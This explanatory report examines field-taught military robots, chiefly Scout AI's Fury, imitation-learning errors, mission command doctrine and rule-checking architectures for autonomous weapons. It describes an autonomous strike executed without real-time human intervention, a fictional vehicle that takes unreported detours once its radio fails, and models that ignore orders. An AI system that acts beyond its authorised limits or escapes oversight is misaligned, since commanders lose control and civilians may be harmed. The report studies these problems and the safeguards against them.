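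*When Disagreement Matters*, which examines disputes over national-security AI, argues that handling disagreement well depends partly on whether it reaches a forum with the authority to settle it. Separate profiles could help bring disagreements to such a forum. A unit could run Ortiz's and Bell's profiles on the same practice cases and list the cases where the profiles differ. The captain and a senior doctor could then decide those cases before the mission, with a lawyer ruling out any unlawful choices.

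## Scout AI's Fury: learning from drivers and taking orders in plain language

Fury is a commercial AI model that drives military ground vehicles, flies drones and takes orders in ordinary English. Scout AI, which Colby Adcock and Collin Otis founded in California in 2024, is developing it for the US military. At its public launch in April 2025, Adcock said the military needed an AI brain like Fury that "understands commander intent", according to Defense One's *Robot maker emerges from stealth with $15M in seed capital*.

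The Husky and the Jackal each learned a narrow skill from a few drives. Fury learns from paid staff who drive all week, and a soldier can then give it a task that none of them demonstrated. Most public information about Fury comes from Scout and its suppliers, and there seems to be no independent measurement of how well it drives or follows orders.

### How drivers train the model

Fury is a vision-language-action model. Flaherty explains in *Swarm control* that engineers build this kind of model by starting with one that already handles images and text. They then train it on recordings that match instructions with the video and vehicle data from the same moments. Scout AI (2025) says the driving system relies only on cameras and calls it "fully learned". If it is fully learned, it lacks the Jackal's main protection, a conventional planner that chooses every command.

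Scout trains Fury at Forge, its centre near Paso Robles, California. According to Foxglove, which supplies software for viewing robot data, former Army and special operations personnel run realistic missions there five days a week. Engineers retrain the model at night, staff run missions with the new version in the morning, and in the afternoon they review the missions and pick out clips for the next round of training. TechCrunch reported in April 2026 that drivers at the company's training range, on a US military base, log their takeovers to improve the model.

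The drivers also talk as they work. Software transcribes remarks such as "Steep Terrain ahead" and aligns them with the video, according to Nominal's *Mission Brief*, a case study by another supplier. Operators can later add what they were thinking, so that the system "can learn to think like them". Annotators criticise the robot's behaviour, a form of evaluative feedback, and engineers make the notes more precise. For example, they might change "Obstacle detected" to "pedestrian - unexpected crossing".

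All this gives the log a place for the driver's reasons, which the sergeant's log lacked. However, the reasons people add afterwards may be tidier than the ones they acted on.

A model can also learn to give reasons without using them. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a study of driving models that write out their reasoning, found that removing the reasoning barely changed the quality of their planned routes, but removing information about the vehicle's own motion and navigation made the routes much worse.

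### Why a copied driver drifts

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how far a cloned policy can go wrong once an error takes it somewhere its teacher never drove. Let T be the number of decisions on a trip and ε the chance that a cloned policy departs from the teacher's action at any one of them, measured in situations the teacher got into. In the worst case, the robot gets every decision wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has made a mistake by decision t is at most tε, so the expected number of wrong decisions is at most

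ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

This is at most εT², the bound in the paper. The bound grows with the square of the trip's length, so a trip twice as long can have four times as many errors.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) reduced this growth with DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot drives, and the teacher records what they would have done in each situation it reaches. The software adds these answers to the data, retrains the policy and repeats. If a good driver could recover from any single mistake with at most u wrong decisions, the bound is roughly uεT plus a small constant, where ε now measures errors in the situations the robot itself gets into.

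The table uses an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a recovery cost of 5. At one decision per second, 1,000 decisions take about 17 minutes.

| Decisions on the trip | Plain cloning: bound on wrong decisions | Interactive correction: bound on wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 (the whole trip) | 5 |

These are upper limits, and a real robot may do far better. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, with a common training method, plain cloning can learn longer tasks without needing more demonstrations. Their result requires limits on the total at stake in each trip and on the complexity of the set of possible policies.

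The problem does show up in practice, though. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a policy to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart. More laps of expert driving didn't improve the cloned policy, because the laps were so alike that they contained little about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track.

The smaller bound also depends on conditions that matter on a battlefield. The policy must be able to imitate the teacher in the new situations too, there must be enough rounds of correction, and mistakes must be easy to recover from. A vehicle that drifts off a track can steer back, so u is small. But if an enemy spots a vehicle that was supposed to stay hidden, good steering can't undo that. The mistake may ruin the rest of the mission, in which case u is close to T and the bound again grows with the square of T.

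Learning from takeovers also differs from DAgger, the method in the proof. A DAgger teacher labels every situation while the robot stays in control. People find this awkward because the vehicle doesn't respond to their steering. *HG-DAgger* (2019) instead lets the person take over and learns only from what they do next. The resulting data shows how to get out of trouble but contains much less about how to avoid it, and DAgger's guarantee doesn't automatically apply.

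Takeovers work well for correcting drift because a driver can see when the vehicle is about to hit a tree. But a driver at Forge has no similar way to see that a smooth, safe route would have defeated a future captain's purpose.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A policy can copy its teacher accurately and still rely on the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) named this problem in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. In their main example, a model learns to drive from video that shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. Drivers usually brake for several frames in a row, so the light predicts braking very well, and the model learns to brake when the light is on. When the model drives by itself, the light stays off until the model brakes, so it may not brake for a pedestrian. A model that couldn't see the dashboard would have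 had to learn to brake in response to pedestrians.

They tested this by letting learners see the teacher's previous action in several simulated tasks, including driving a car up a hill and playing the Atari racing game Enduro. The learners performed worse with the extra information. They also cite earlier driving research in which a model given its recent history predicted recorded drives better than one without it, but collided more often and needed more interventions on the road. A low error on recordings is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned why the driver braked.

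To fix this, they trained a policy that could use different sets of cues, then chose among the sets by letting the policy act or by asking an expert. Takeovers also help identify the right cues. If the robot fails to brake for a pedestrian and the driver steps in, the training data then includes an example with a pedestrian and no light.

Takeovers can't show a model which of two cues to follow if the cues always occur together at the training site. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* gives an example from the Second World War. Soviet trainers taught dogs carrying explosives to run under German tanks but practiced with Soviet tanks, and the dogs' first use in combat was a disaster. For Fury, the equivalent might be a model trained only on enemy trucks parked alone in dry Californian clearings.

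A model can learn to ignore the order itself. If one type of scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the model can pick the right action from the picture alone. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tested vision-language-action models on simulated tasks with a robot arm. Modest changes to the camera angle or the arm's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%, and the models tended to ignore the instruction altogether. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), models kept making the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target object, and their actions didn't change when the instruction was gibberish.

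The models in those tests date from 2025 and moved objects on a table, so newer driving models may do better. A simple test would be to give the vehicle different orders in the same scene and see whether its behavior changes. There seems to be no published result of this kind for Fury.

### From an order to a strike

On 18 February 2026, Scout released a video in which Fury carried out a strike in central California. According to Scout AI (2026), a commander entered an objective, and Fury wrote a plan and submitted it for approval. It then assigned tasks in English to a ground vehicle and several drones. When one drone found the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others, and the mission ended with an assessment of the damage.

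The target was an unarmed truck, according to TechSpot. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) planned the operation and delegated tasks to smaller models, with about 10 billion parameters, on the vehicle and the drones. The smaller models commanded the software that drove the vehicle and flew the drones. TechSpot also reports that nobody intervened in real time as the drone attacked.

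Scout has described the human role differently to different audiences. In its February release, it said that Fury "keeps the human at the center" and that a human operator stayed in the loop to supervise. In its April announcement of a $100 million investment, carried by Intelligence Community News, it called the same kind of demonstration a "fully autonomous, end-to-end strike mission". A Scout job advert describes an AI mission commander that directs drones to search, identify and strike "with minimal human input".

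These descriptions can all be true if the commander approved the plan and the system carried it out. But the commander approved it before the drones had found the truck, and Scout describes no separate approval of the target. If a family's van had pulled up beside the truck after that approval, the commander could not have taken it into account when approving the plan.

In the Army's demonstration at Fort Knox, Kentucky, on 15 October 2026, the human operator's decision came later. *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (Campbell and Slayton, 2026) describes four vehicles from RACER, a DARPA programme for autonomous off-road driving. None of them was Scout's. One climbed a hill using satellite imagery, detected a possible target halfway up and stopped. Two others moved forward in support before a simulated rocket strike hit a target about 300 yards away. The operator could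 review what the vehicles had found and then decide whether to launch an explosive drone.

US European Command asked for the demonstration to explore whether such vehicles could go ahead of troops and find enemy forces. An operator who reviews what the vehicle found has facts that a commander approving a plan doesn't have. The review is a strong safeguard only if the operator has a clear enough picture and enough time to say no.

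### Where a purpose can get lost

Fury's layers create another problem for a commander, because part of an order can be lost between the planning model and the driving model. Suppose the captain tells Fury, "Get blood to the post as fast as possible, but keep vehicles away from the farmhouses, because families have moved back." The planning model interprets this correctly but sends the vehicle only the task, "Drive to the observation post by the fastest route." The driving model receives nothing about the farmhouses or the families, and it may pass close to the walls because the drivers at Forge often did.

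The planner could include the houses in the task, or send waypoints that avoid them. Scout says its orchestrator, the part of Fury that coordinates the fleet, enforces limits on timing, priorities and "operational authorities". According to TechSpot, Otis also said the software is designed to operate under defined rules of engagement. The company has published little about how those limits reach the driving model. An engineer investigating a bad route would need the text at each step to tell whether the error occurred when the planner interpreted the captain's order or when the driving model carried out the planner's instructions.

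Other companies are planning similar arrangements. The chief executive of Rivet, which makes smart glasses, wants a soldier to command an AI agent that commands the robots (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*).

### Whose choices end up in the vehicle

The sergeant both taught her robot and gave it its tasks. With Fury, different people do each part, most of them long before the mission. According to Scout AI's job adverts, its *Senior Mission Operator* designs the data collection plans, its *Mission Operator* operates the vehicles, and its *AI Technician* selects and prepares the recordings.

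| Who | What they choose | Do they know the order for the mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Senior operators at Scout | Which missions and terrain to record | No |
| Hired drivers | Routes, speeds, when to take over, what to say aloud | No |
| Annotators and technicians | Which driving counts as good, which clips to use | No |
| Engineers | How the model learns and how tasks pass between its layers | No |
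| Soldier giving the order | The wording of the task | Yes |
| Commander | The purpose, and whether to approve the plan | Yes |

The two people who know the purpose contribute a few sentences. The vehicle relies largely on the habits of the drivers it learned from to settle what those sentences leave open, such as how close to pass a wall or how fast to drive past a house. Foxglove describes Forge's staff as former soldiers and special operators, but the advert for drivers asks for off-road and mechanical experience and doesn't list military service as a requirement.

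Using hired drivers does have advantages. Scout can ask them to repeat a trip at night, after rain or under a different order, and this variety helps distinguish between possible reasons for a driver's choice. Engineers can test a version of the model before releasing it. Because the model learns from many missions, one captain's expired order is less likely to shape it than it was to shape the sergeant's robot.

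It also means that Fury, as Scout trains it at Forge, isn't yet field-taught in the sense used here, because its teachers work for the developer. That would change if soldiers' takeovers went into the training data after delivery. A step in this direction came on 14 April 2026, when troops from the 1st Cavalry Division tried Scout's driving model at Fort Hood, Texas. According to *The First Team tests autonomous vehicles* (Winston and Stewart, 2026), the aim was to improve the system with the soldiers' feedback. It isn't public whether the soldiers only gave comments or whether recordings of their driving also trained the model.

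Three days later, a company commander and a supply specialist from the division described a self-driving Polaris MRZR Alpha, a light off-road vehicle. In *1st Cavalry Division tests self-driving vehicles*, Stewart and Winston (2026) credit the system to an unnamed industry partner.

### Obeying an order and understanding its purpose

In October 2025, six months before the Fort Hood trial, the Army described what it wanted. Brigadier General Travis McIntosh of the 101st Airborne Division complained that a drone ambush required four soldiers: one to fly, one to guard, one to carry equipment and one to set up antennas. McIntosh said autonomy would start to help "when we can fly drones by command, not by pilot", and when drones can "understand commander's intent". Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* reports these two conditions as a single threshold.

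Flying by command and understanding intent are different abilities. A drone that flies by command goes where a soldier tells it to go. Understanding intent, in the doctrinal sense, includes recognising when the task no longer serves its purpose. On the same panel, Major General Clair Gill described using language models to tell drones what to do, after which algorithms carry it out "in a very disciplined fashion". That describes flying by command well, but disciplined execution could be the wrong response when circumstances have changed.

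Scout's video and the Fort Knox demonstration are evidence of the first, but much weaker evidence of the second, because a system that only follows the words of an order would usually do the same thing in a straightforward mission.

Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a system grasps the purpose of an order or that it only follows the wording. The order is to destroy a truck, and the purpose is to stop the enemy moving ammunition that night. If the truck is where the order says, a system that grasps the purpose might succeed 95% of the time and one that follows the wording 90%. After one success, the probability that the system grasps the purpose is

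0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The observer has learned almost nothing. Now suppose the drones find the truck burnt out and the enemy loading the ammunition onto a boat. A system that grasps the purpose might hold its fire and report back 80% of the time, and one that follows the wording 10%. If the system holds its fire, the probability rises to

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89

The percentages are invented, but a test tells an observer more when the wording and the purpose call for different actions.

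Fury may be better at this than the public demonstrations show. According to New Atlas, it can handle an order such as "find the red vehicle" by sending out scouts and changing its plan if it can't see one. Commanders expect subordinates to do this kind of replanning while keeping the same goal. Large language models are also good at inferring why someone might give an order, so a planner that receives the captain's purpose in words could well infer that a burnt-out truck no longer matters. But if the order doesn't include the purpose, the planner must guess it, and asking is much better than guessing when the order is to use force.

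The Army's own trials mostly test whether the vehicles are reliable and useful. *Army awards three OTA agreements for UxS Autonomy* (John, 2025) reports agreements worth about $15.5 million in total with Scout and two competitors, Forterra and Overland AI. Each company was to put its software on Army vehicles for soldiers to evaluate in May 2026. Scout said at the time that later Army purchases might reach $150 million and that Edge Case Research would independently check Scout's safety case. The evaluation's results don't seem to be public.

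In August 2026, the Army chose six companies to build prototypes for carrying supplies and casualties near the front, a job much like the sergeant's supply run. *U.S. Army announces vendors for Infantry Last Tactical Mile Operations* (John, 2026) describes the project. Breaking Defense's list of the companies includes Forterra, Overland AI and Hendrick Motorsports, but not Scout. Fury has driven Hendrick's NOMAD vehicle, according to Defense and Munitions, but that doesn't show that Hendrick's Army prototype uses Fury.

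## Treating the robot as a subordinate under mission command

The generals who want drones to understand commander's intent are asking for something the Army already expects of corporals. Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaves them to decide how. In April 2026, four researchers in Australia proposed commanding robots the same way. A field-taught robot is an interesting test of that idea because, like a junior soldier, it learned part of its job by copying someone more experienced.

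### What the doctrine requires of a subordinate

The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces the doctrine to the Prussian reforms that followed Napoleon's victory at Jena in 1806. The reformers realised that officers in the field often had a better picture of a battle than the general staff, and needed the authority to act on it. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who kept intervening took over other people's work and soon had more than he could do. Germany wrote the approach into its drill regulations in 1888 as *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics". It required officers to adapt to what they saw, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions.

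The 2019 manual is probably still in force. U.S. Army Europe and Africa's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from March, lists no later edition. The manual sets out seven principles, which ask the following of a subordinate:

- **Competence:** perform assigned tasks to standard, through training and experience.
- **Mutual trust:** earn the commander's confidence, and rely on the commander to back decisions made in good faith.
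- **Shared understanding:** have the same picture of the situation and the operation's purpose as the commander. The manual warns that this picture is perishable, so people have to keep talking.
- **Commander's intent:** remember the purpose and end state, and use them when the plan fails.
- **Mission orders:** take an order that states the result and work out the method.
- **Disciplined initiative:** follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act to achieve the intent and report when possible.
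- **Risk acceptance:** act decisively when the outcome is uncertain, without gambling.

One of the manual's examples is Ulysses Grant's letter to William Sherman of 4 April 1864. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's Confederate army and damage the enemy's war resources. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman replied six days later that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. Grant could tell from this reply, before the campaign began, that Sherman understood how his part served the overall plan.

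Under the manual, commanders can delegate authority but stay responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

### From human control to human command

Much of the debate about autonomous weapons has centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues draw on earlier reviews to identify four common elements: operators know the system well enough to make informed decisions about it; they have the ability and time to intervene; designers have tested the system thoroughly and made it predictable; and somebody is accountable for it from design to disposal.

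Hepworth and colleagues think this standard fails in combat. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and waiting for a person gives up the speed that made the machine attractive. They also find it paradoxical to field an autonomous system and then hold it back for human oversight. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, in which the commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the robot chooses how to carry out the task within them.

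S. K. Devitt had used the same phrase in 2023 for a different idea. According to Hepworth and colleagues, Devitt proposed advance control directives, modelled on the documents in which patients state ahead of time how doctors should treat them. A commander would specify beforehand what a system may do in a range of scenarios, and an investigator could check a robot's actions against the directive fairly easily. Hepworth and colleagues' version is harder to check, but it is meant to cover situations that nobody thought to list.

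They illustrate it with a fictional evacuation. An unconscious soldier needs surgery, and enemy air defences rule out an aircraft. The commander gives an unmanned ground vehicle its mission aloud. The vehicle offers three routes: one fast and exposed, one partly covered, and one slow and well hidden. The commander picks the partly covered route and prioritises concealment over speed. The vehicle must report if it becomes too exposed or if a detour would add more than 5% to the travel time. It repeats the main points back, much as Sherman did.

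On the way, the vehicle raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2–3%. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and getting round it would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, which doesn't get through, and takes the detour. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

A soldier who did this would be following the manual, which tells subordinates who cannot reach their commander to act if they can do so within the intent. But the order's 5% limit, read literally, applies to each detour separately, so the vehicle could make four 4% detours and lengthen the trip by 17% without reporting any of them. A more serious problem is that losing the radio link gave the vehicle more freedom, and an enemy can cut that link by jamming. A commander might accept this for a limit on travel time but surely not for a limit on driving near occupied houses. The order would need to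 state which limits the vehicle may relax when the radio fails and which it may never relax.

The fictional vehicle had also been trained, evaluated and certified for this kind of mission in the months before it. If a sergeant had since taught it to drive close to walls, the certificate would no longer describe the vehicle that set off with the casualty.

### Which principles can a machine meet?

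The table compares the ratings in Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) with Hepworth and colleagues' revisions of them.

| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Yes |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Yes and no | Yes, in a functional sense |
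| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Yes, within set limits |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Bunker was cautious partly because machines do not "understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice", a remark quoted by AUSA, the association that published the paper. The shared understanding that Hepworth and colleagues ask for is less demanding. The machine must have a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent, and the commander must be able to have confidence in how it performs.

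The evidence for their higher ratings is still thin. They cite recent advances in AI, but their main support is the evacuation story, which they wrote so that the vehicle behaves well. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding, and a plain "yes" in that row seems hard to justify until somebody does.

Teaching a robot in the field makes several of the ratings more doubtful. Its competence can change with every lesson, so a test from Monday may not cover what it learned on Tuesday. The lack of mutual trust may do little harm, though. Soldiers take more initiative when they believe their commander will support them, but a robot doesn't need that encouragement. The unit still needs well-founded confidence in the robot, and each new lesson makes the robot's past record a weaker basis for it.

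Mission orders are the hardest to apply to a robot taught by recorded drives, because they specify a result and leave the method open, while a drive shows only a method without its purpose. The sergeant received a mission order from her captain, turned it into a route, and passed only the route to the robot. If the robot also accepts spoken orders, they can conflict with what it learned from the drives. The captain's current order should take precedence, but some of the vision-language-action models described earlier did not follow instructions when the scene was familiar.

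Initiative is hard for a similar reason. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their planned drop zones. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. German estimates of their numbers ran as high as ten times the real figure, according to the Army's manual. The paratroopers could improvise because they knew they were there to keep the enemy away from the landings. A robot that had only learned to copy their rehearsals would have landed somewhere its training didn't cover, without knowing the purpose of the mission.

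A machine may be good at estimating risk, but someone else has to decide how much is acceptable. A taught robot can learn a level of acceptable risk from its operator without anyone choosing it, as the Jackal did when one takeover shrank its safety margin.

### A lesson that outlives its order

In an invented example, the sergeant has taught her robot under an order to stay hidden. The road to the post is 2 kilometres long, and the enemy can see 1.5 kilometres of it. The covered route is 3.6 kilometres long and exposed only for the last 200 metres, where it crosses open ground. From her drives, the robot has learned a cost of 1 for every hundred metres travelled and an extra 2 for every hundred metres exposed:

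- the road costs 20 + 2 × 15 = 50
- the covered route costs 36 + 2 × 2 = 40

So the robot takes the covered route, as she did.

Then the captain gives a new order to get batteries to the post by dawn, at 06:00, even if the enemy sees the robot. Soldiers finish loading it at 05:15. At 1.2 metres per second, the road takes about 28 minutes and the covered route takes 50. The robot still weighs routes as it did before, so it takes the covered route and arrives at 06:05. It misses the deadline, and because it reaches the open ground just after dawn, the covered route no longer hides it very well either.

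Somebody could reduce the penalty for exposure, and the robot would take the road once the penalty fell below about 1.23. But it would then also take the road under the next order to stay hidden, unless somebody remembered to restore the original value.

A better fix is to leave the learned costs alone and treat the deadline as a limit. The software first rejects any route that would arrive after 06:00, then picks the one with the lowest learned cost from the rest, which is the road. This works as long as the deadline matters. If the captain set it so that a patrol would have the batteries before leaving at dawn, but the patrol is now leaving at noon, a soldier who knew the reason would switch back to the covered route. The robot would still take the road and needlessly risk revealing the post.

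More practice may not remove an old habit. *Trust in Sparse Supervisory Control* (Lange, Verbancsics and colleagues, 2013) describes FALCONET, a training system whose software agents first learned to imitate a human trainer and then practised to improve their scores. They performed at least as well as agents that had only practised, but agents with different trainers still had recognisably different "quirks". An observer could interpret these quirks, which suggests that people may be able to spot a habit that no longer suits the order.

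People may misread the habit, though. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its reward function gives too much weight to familiar data. Soldiers could easily take this for loyalty and treat the vehicle like a military working dog. If they find the habit endearing, they are less likely to look for its cause.

One precaution would be to store each lesson with the order it served, the name of whoever approved it and an expiry date. When the order ended, the robot would go back to its earlier behaviour unless someone renewed the lesson. But some lessons deserve to last. A way of crossing a ditch without tipping over is useful under almost any order, and a unit that deleted everything would have to teach it again. Skills can be hard to separate from priorities because one drive often contains both. The sergeant may have driven slowly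 along the tree line partly because of the roots and partly to keep the noise down.

### Where the comparison with a soldier breaks down

A private who learned to drive from the sergeant might also pick up her preference for tree lines, so copying doesn't by itself make a robot a worse subordinate than a soldier. The private differs from the robot in what else the private has learned and can do about a habit that no longer makes sense.

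The private can ask why the unit goes the long way round. A robot with a language model can also ask questions if engineers build that in, but something has to prompt it to ask. The private might notice washing on a line at the farmhouse, realise that families have moved back and wonder whether the route is still a good idea. According to Lange and colleagues, shared language and education help human commanders and crews trust each other, and autonomous systems lack that background.

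Soldiers must also refuse clearly illegal orders. A runtime constraint can block an action that someone has already described as forbidden, but a robot also has to refuse to be taught illegal actions. If an operator demonstrated a route through a hospital courtyard to avoid enemy fire, a private should object, but software that learns from demonstrations would normally add the drive to its training data.

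A court can punish a soldier but not a robot, so responsibility stays with people. A sergeant may have taught the robot a habit and a captain may have given it an order, and each may have been unaware of what the other contributed to its behaviour.

### The case for command and the case for control

Supporters of command have a good argument that the robot needs instructions for when the radio fails, whatever anyone calls them. A rule that it must always stop and wait would have left the casualty beside the fallen tree. Supervision also takes people, which leaves fewer soldiers free for other work. Young and Kott (2016), in *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots*, consider leaving three to five small robots to guard a cleared building so that a squad can move on. They report that in experiments with similar systems, controlling the robots took a dedicated expert, whom some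 called a "Robotic NCO".

Giving software more freedom over methods can also improve results. Lange and colleagues compared scripted and learned tactics for simulated vehicles on patrol. Both did equally well on the training task. When the team grew from seven vehicles to eleven, the learned tactics missed no threats, while the scripted ones showed no significant improvement. But the researchers found the learned tactics difficult to interpret, and argue that a commander must be able to recognise when a team's decisions depart from intent.

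Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of responsibility always exists, because people make a series of decisions before any system reaches the field. They therefore reject the idea that autonomy leaves an accountability gap.

Defenders of direct control could reply that there may be nobody in such a chain who could have foreseen what the robot would do. Holding a commander responsible afterwards also doesn't help the people the robot harmed. Someone watching and able to step in might have prevented the harm, even if nobody had thought to write a rule against it.

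The Army's own doctrine also gives them some support. The manual treats mission command as dependent on circumstances. When commanders decide how tightly to control a subordinate, they should consider the level of training, trust and shared understanding, and how legally and ethically ambiguous the situation is. A robot that learned something new yesterday would do badly on most of these criteria. The manual also reserves greater delegation for subordinates who have shown competence and judgement.

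The two sides are closer than they sound. Hepworth and colleagues sometimes describe human control as micromanagement, but their own definition requires only that someone have enough awareness, time and ability to intervene, not that they steer the robot. Their fictional commander chose the route, set the reporting limits and received updates, which nearly meets that definition until the radio fails. The two sides still disagree about how much a robot may do on its own after that.

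How much freedom the robot has should probably depend on the task. A supply robot that loses contact could often continue within its limits, but a robot that might use force should have much less freedom. After any new lesson, it would make sense to supervise the robot closely until it has performed well under several different orders.

### Putting intent into a form a machine can use

Attempts to give robots high-level orders predate today's language models. Young and Kott, whose survey draws mostly on work from 2009 and earlier, describe "playbooks", in which a soldier picks a ready-made plan and adjusts its settings. They also describe KAoS, a system that turns written policies into rules and enforces them on robots. Both give the robot something precise to follow, but Young and Kott warn that this precision can burden a commander.

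They also point out that people and robots may describe the world in different terms. A soldier might tell a robot to watch "a shed in the back". The robot's map may have no label for the shed, or the robot may not have mapped that side of the building yet. Modern image and language models are much better at matching words to objects, but a robot still can't find a shed its sensors haven't reached.

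Hepworth and colleagues cite two more recent efforts, both involving members of their group. JSwarm is a compact language for guiding swarms, based on the structure of Jingulu, an Aboriginal language. Onto4MAT is an ontology (a formal list of concepts and how they relate) that people and machines can use to describe decisions, roles, constraints and the reasons for them.

The invented record below shows how the captain's order for the batteries might look in such a form.

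| Part of the order | Entry | What the robot needs in order to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A patrol needs the batteries before it leaves | News of any change to the patrol's plans |
| End state | Batteries at the post by 06:00 | A clock and its own position |
| End state | The enemy doesn't know where the post is | Intelligence from other people |
| Limit | Stay 50 metres from inhabited houses | An up-to-date map of which houses are inhabited |
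| Expiry | The order ends on delivery | Confirmation from the post |

The robot can check its arrival time by itself, but the arrival-time entry is hardly different from an ordinary instruction. The record is a statement of intent because it includes the purpose, which is useful only if someone tells the robot when the patrol's plans change.

A written record does have one advantage over a briefing because, as Young and Kott note, a force could change rules of engagement faster in its robots than among soldiers in the field. This applies only to rules that the robot stores separately, not to habits it learned from an operator. Lange and colleagues also doubt that a person would understand how a neural network processes a command, even if people and machines can both read it.

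*Scalable Interactive Machine Learning for Future Command and Control* (Madison, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024) describes an Army Research Laboratory plan to bring interactive teaching to headquarters. Software would propose courses of action, and staff would improve them through instructions, demonstrations, corrections and ratings. Nicholas Waytowich, who worked on the plan, also worked on Deep TAMER, the system that learned to bowl from people's ratings. The plan concerns planning software more than robots on the ground, but the two share many open problems.

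Most existing methods learn from one person or treat feedback from several people as if it came from one. Madison and colleagues want software that can handle conflicting feedback and weight it by expertise, without losing critical information that only a few people have. They also want people at several levels of command to guide the same system. Existing methods typically have two levels and accept human feedback at only one, so a captain typically couldn't change the robot's goals while a sergeant corrected its driving.

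They also hope such systems will keep a unit's knowledge when people move on. That would be a clear benefit for the ditch crossing. But the same memory could preserve the tree-line habit after the sergeant and the captain have left and nobody remembers the order that explained it.

In July 2026, the Army announced that its new command network, Next Generation Command and Control, was ready to spread across the force. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), the network lets every level from soldier to corps run AI software on shared data. It could help new orders reach robots quickly, but its rollout doesn't show that anyone has solved the learning problems in the 2024 plan. The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance published in October, still treats fielding robots at scale, with command and control that keeps pace, as unfinished work.

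## Writing rules of engagement as limits a machine can check

A runtime constraint blocks a robot's proposed actions if they break a written rule. Its main attraction is that an engineer can change the rule in minutes, while retraining the robot to drop a habit can take days. In the river experiments, the rule shaped what the software learned. A runtime constraint instead acts while the robot is operating, and it applies to taught habits as it does to any other behaviour.

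Three projects have tried to write the laws of war and the rules of engagement as limits a machine can check. The ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's team at Georgia Tech developed between 2007 and 2009, checks each shot a robot proposes to fire. The Naval Postgraduate School's Ethical Control project checks the mission plan. The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), a proposal from November 2026, also checks who authorised the action.

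### Checking the shot, the plan and the authority

The governor sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out. It is named after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report to the US Army, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" with limits drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

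Each rule in the governor has a plain-English description, a legal origin, an on-off switch and a logical condition. The condition for the rule protecting cultural property is

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the software has identified the target with enough confidence. Rules from the law of war are kept in a long-term store, and two people must approve any change to them. The current mission's rules of engagement are kept in a short-term store.

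When the robot proposes to fire, the governor works through four steps:

1. It checks that confidence in the target's identity is above the mission's threshold.
2. It tests every active prohibition and blocks the shot if any of them applies.
3. It looks for an obligation to fire, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", and blocks the shot if there is none.
4. It searches for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm to civilians and buildings acceptable, given the target's importance. If it finds none, it blocks the shot.

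The robot may therefore attack a lawful target only if the mission's rules also require the attack. When the governor blocks a shot, it reports which rule caused the block so that the robot or its operator can make a new plan.

The Ethical Control project started from how navies give orders to people. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a mission as a chart of goals, such as "search area A". Each goal has up to three exits: success, final failure, and a constraint exit, which the robot takes when it recognises that continuing would break a limit. The constraint exit can lead to a different goal or to a human commander.

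Before launch, software translates the chart into an ontology and checks it for gaps and contradictions. One rule is that a vehicle can't take on a mission unless it can recognise every constraint in it. Brutzman (2020), in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems using Formal Mission Ontologies for Undersea Warfare*, adds that an officer should be able to read the mission and say "yes, I understand and approve". If the officer can't, the mission probably needs rewriting.

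AULA, proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), adds a chain of authority. It would register each AI system under the organisation responsible for it. That organisation's orders, including rules of engagement, targeting directives and commander's intent, would become clauses that each pair a paragraph of ordinary text with a rule software can evaluate. Before the system acts, a component called the legal interlock would allow the action, deny it, escalate it to a named person, or forward it to a computer that has the missing information.

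Under AULA, the robot could carry out some classes of attack only if several officers' separate systems all returned "allow". The commander would also set the area, period and types of target in advance, and the robot would have no authority to attack outside those limits. The limits would still apply if the robot lost its radio link, whereas in the fictional evacuation described earlier, losing the radio gave the vehicle more freedom.

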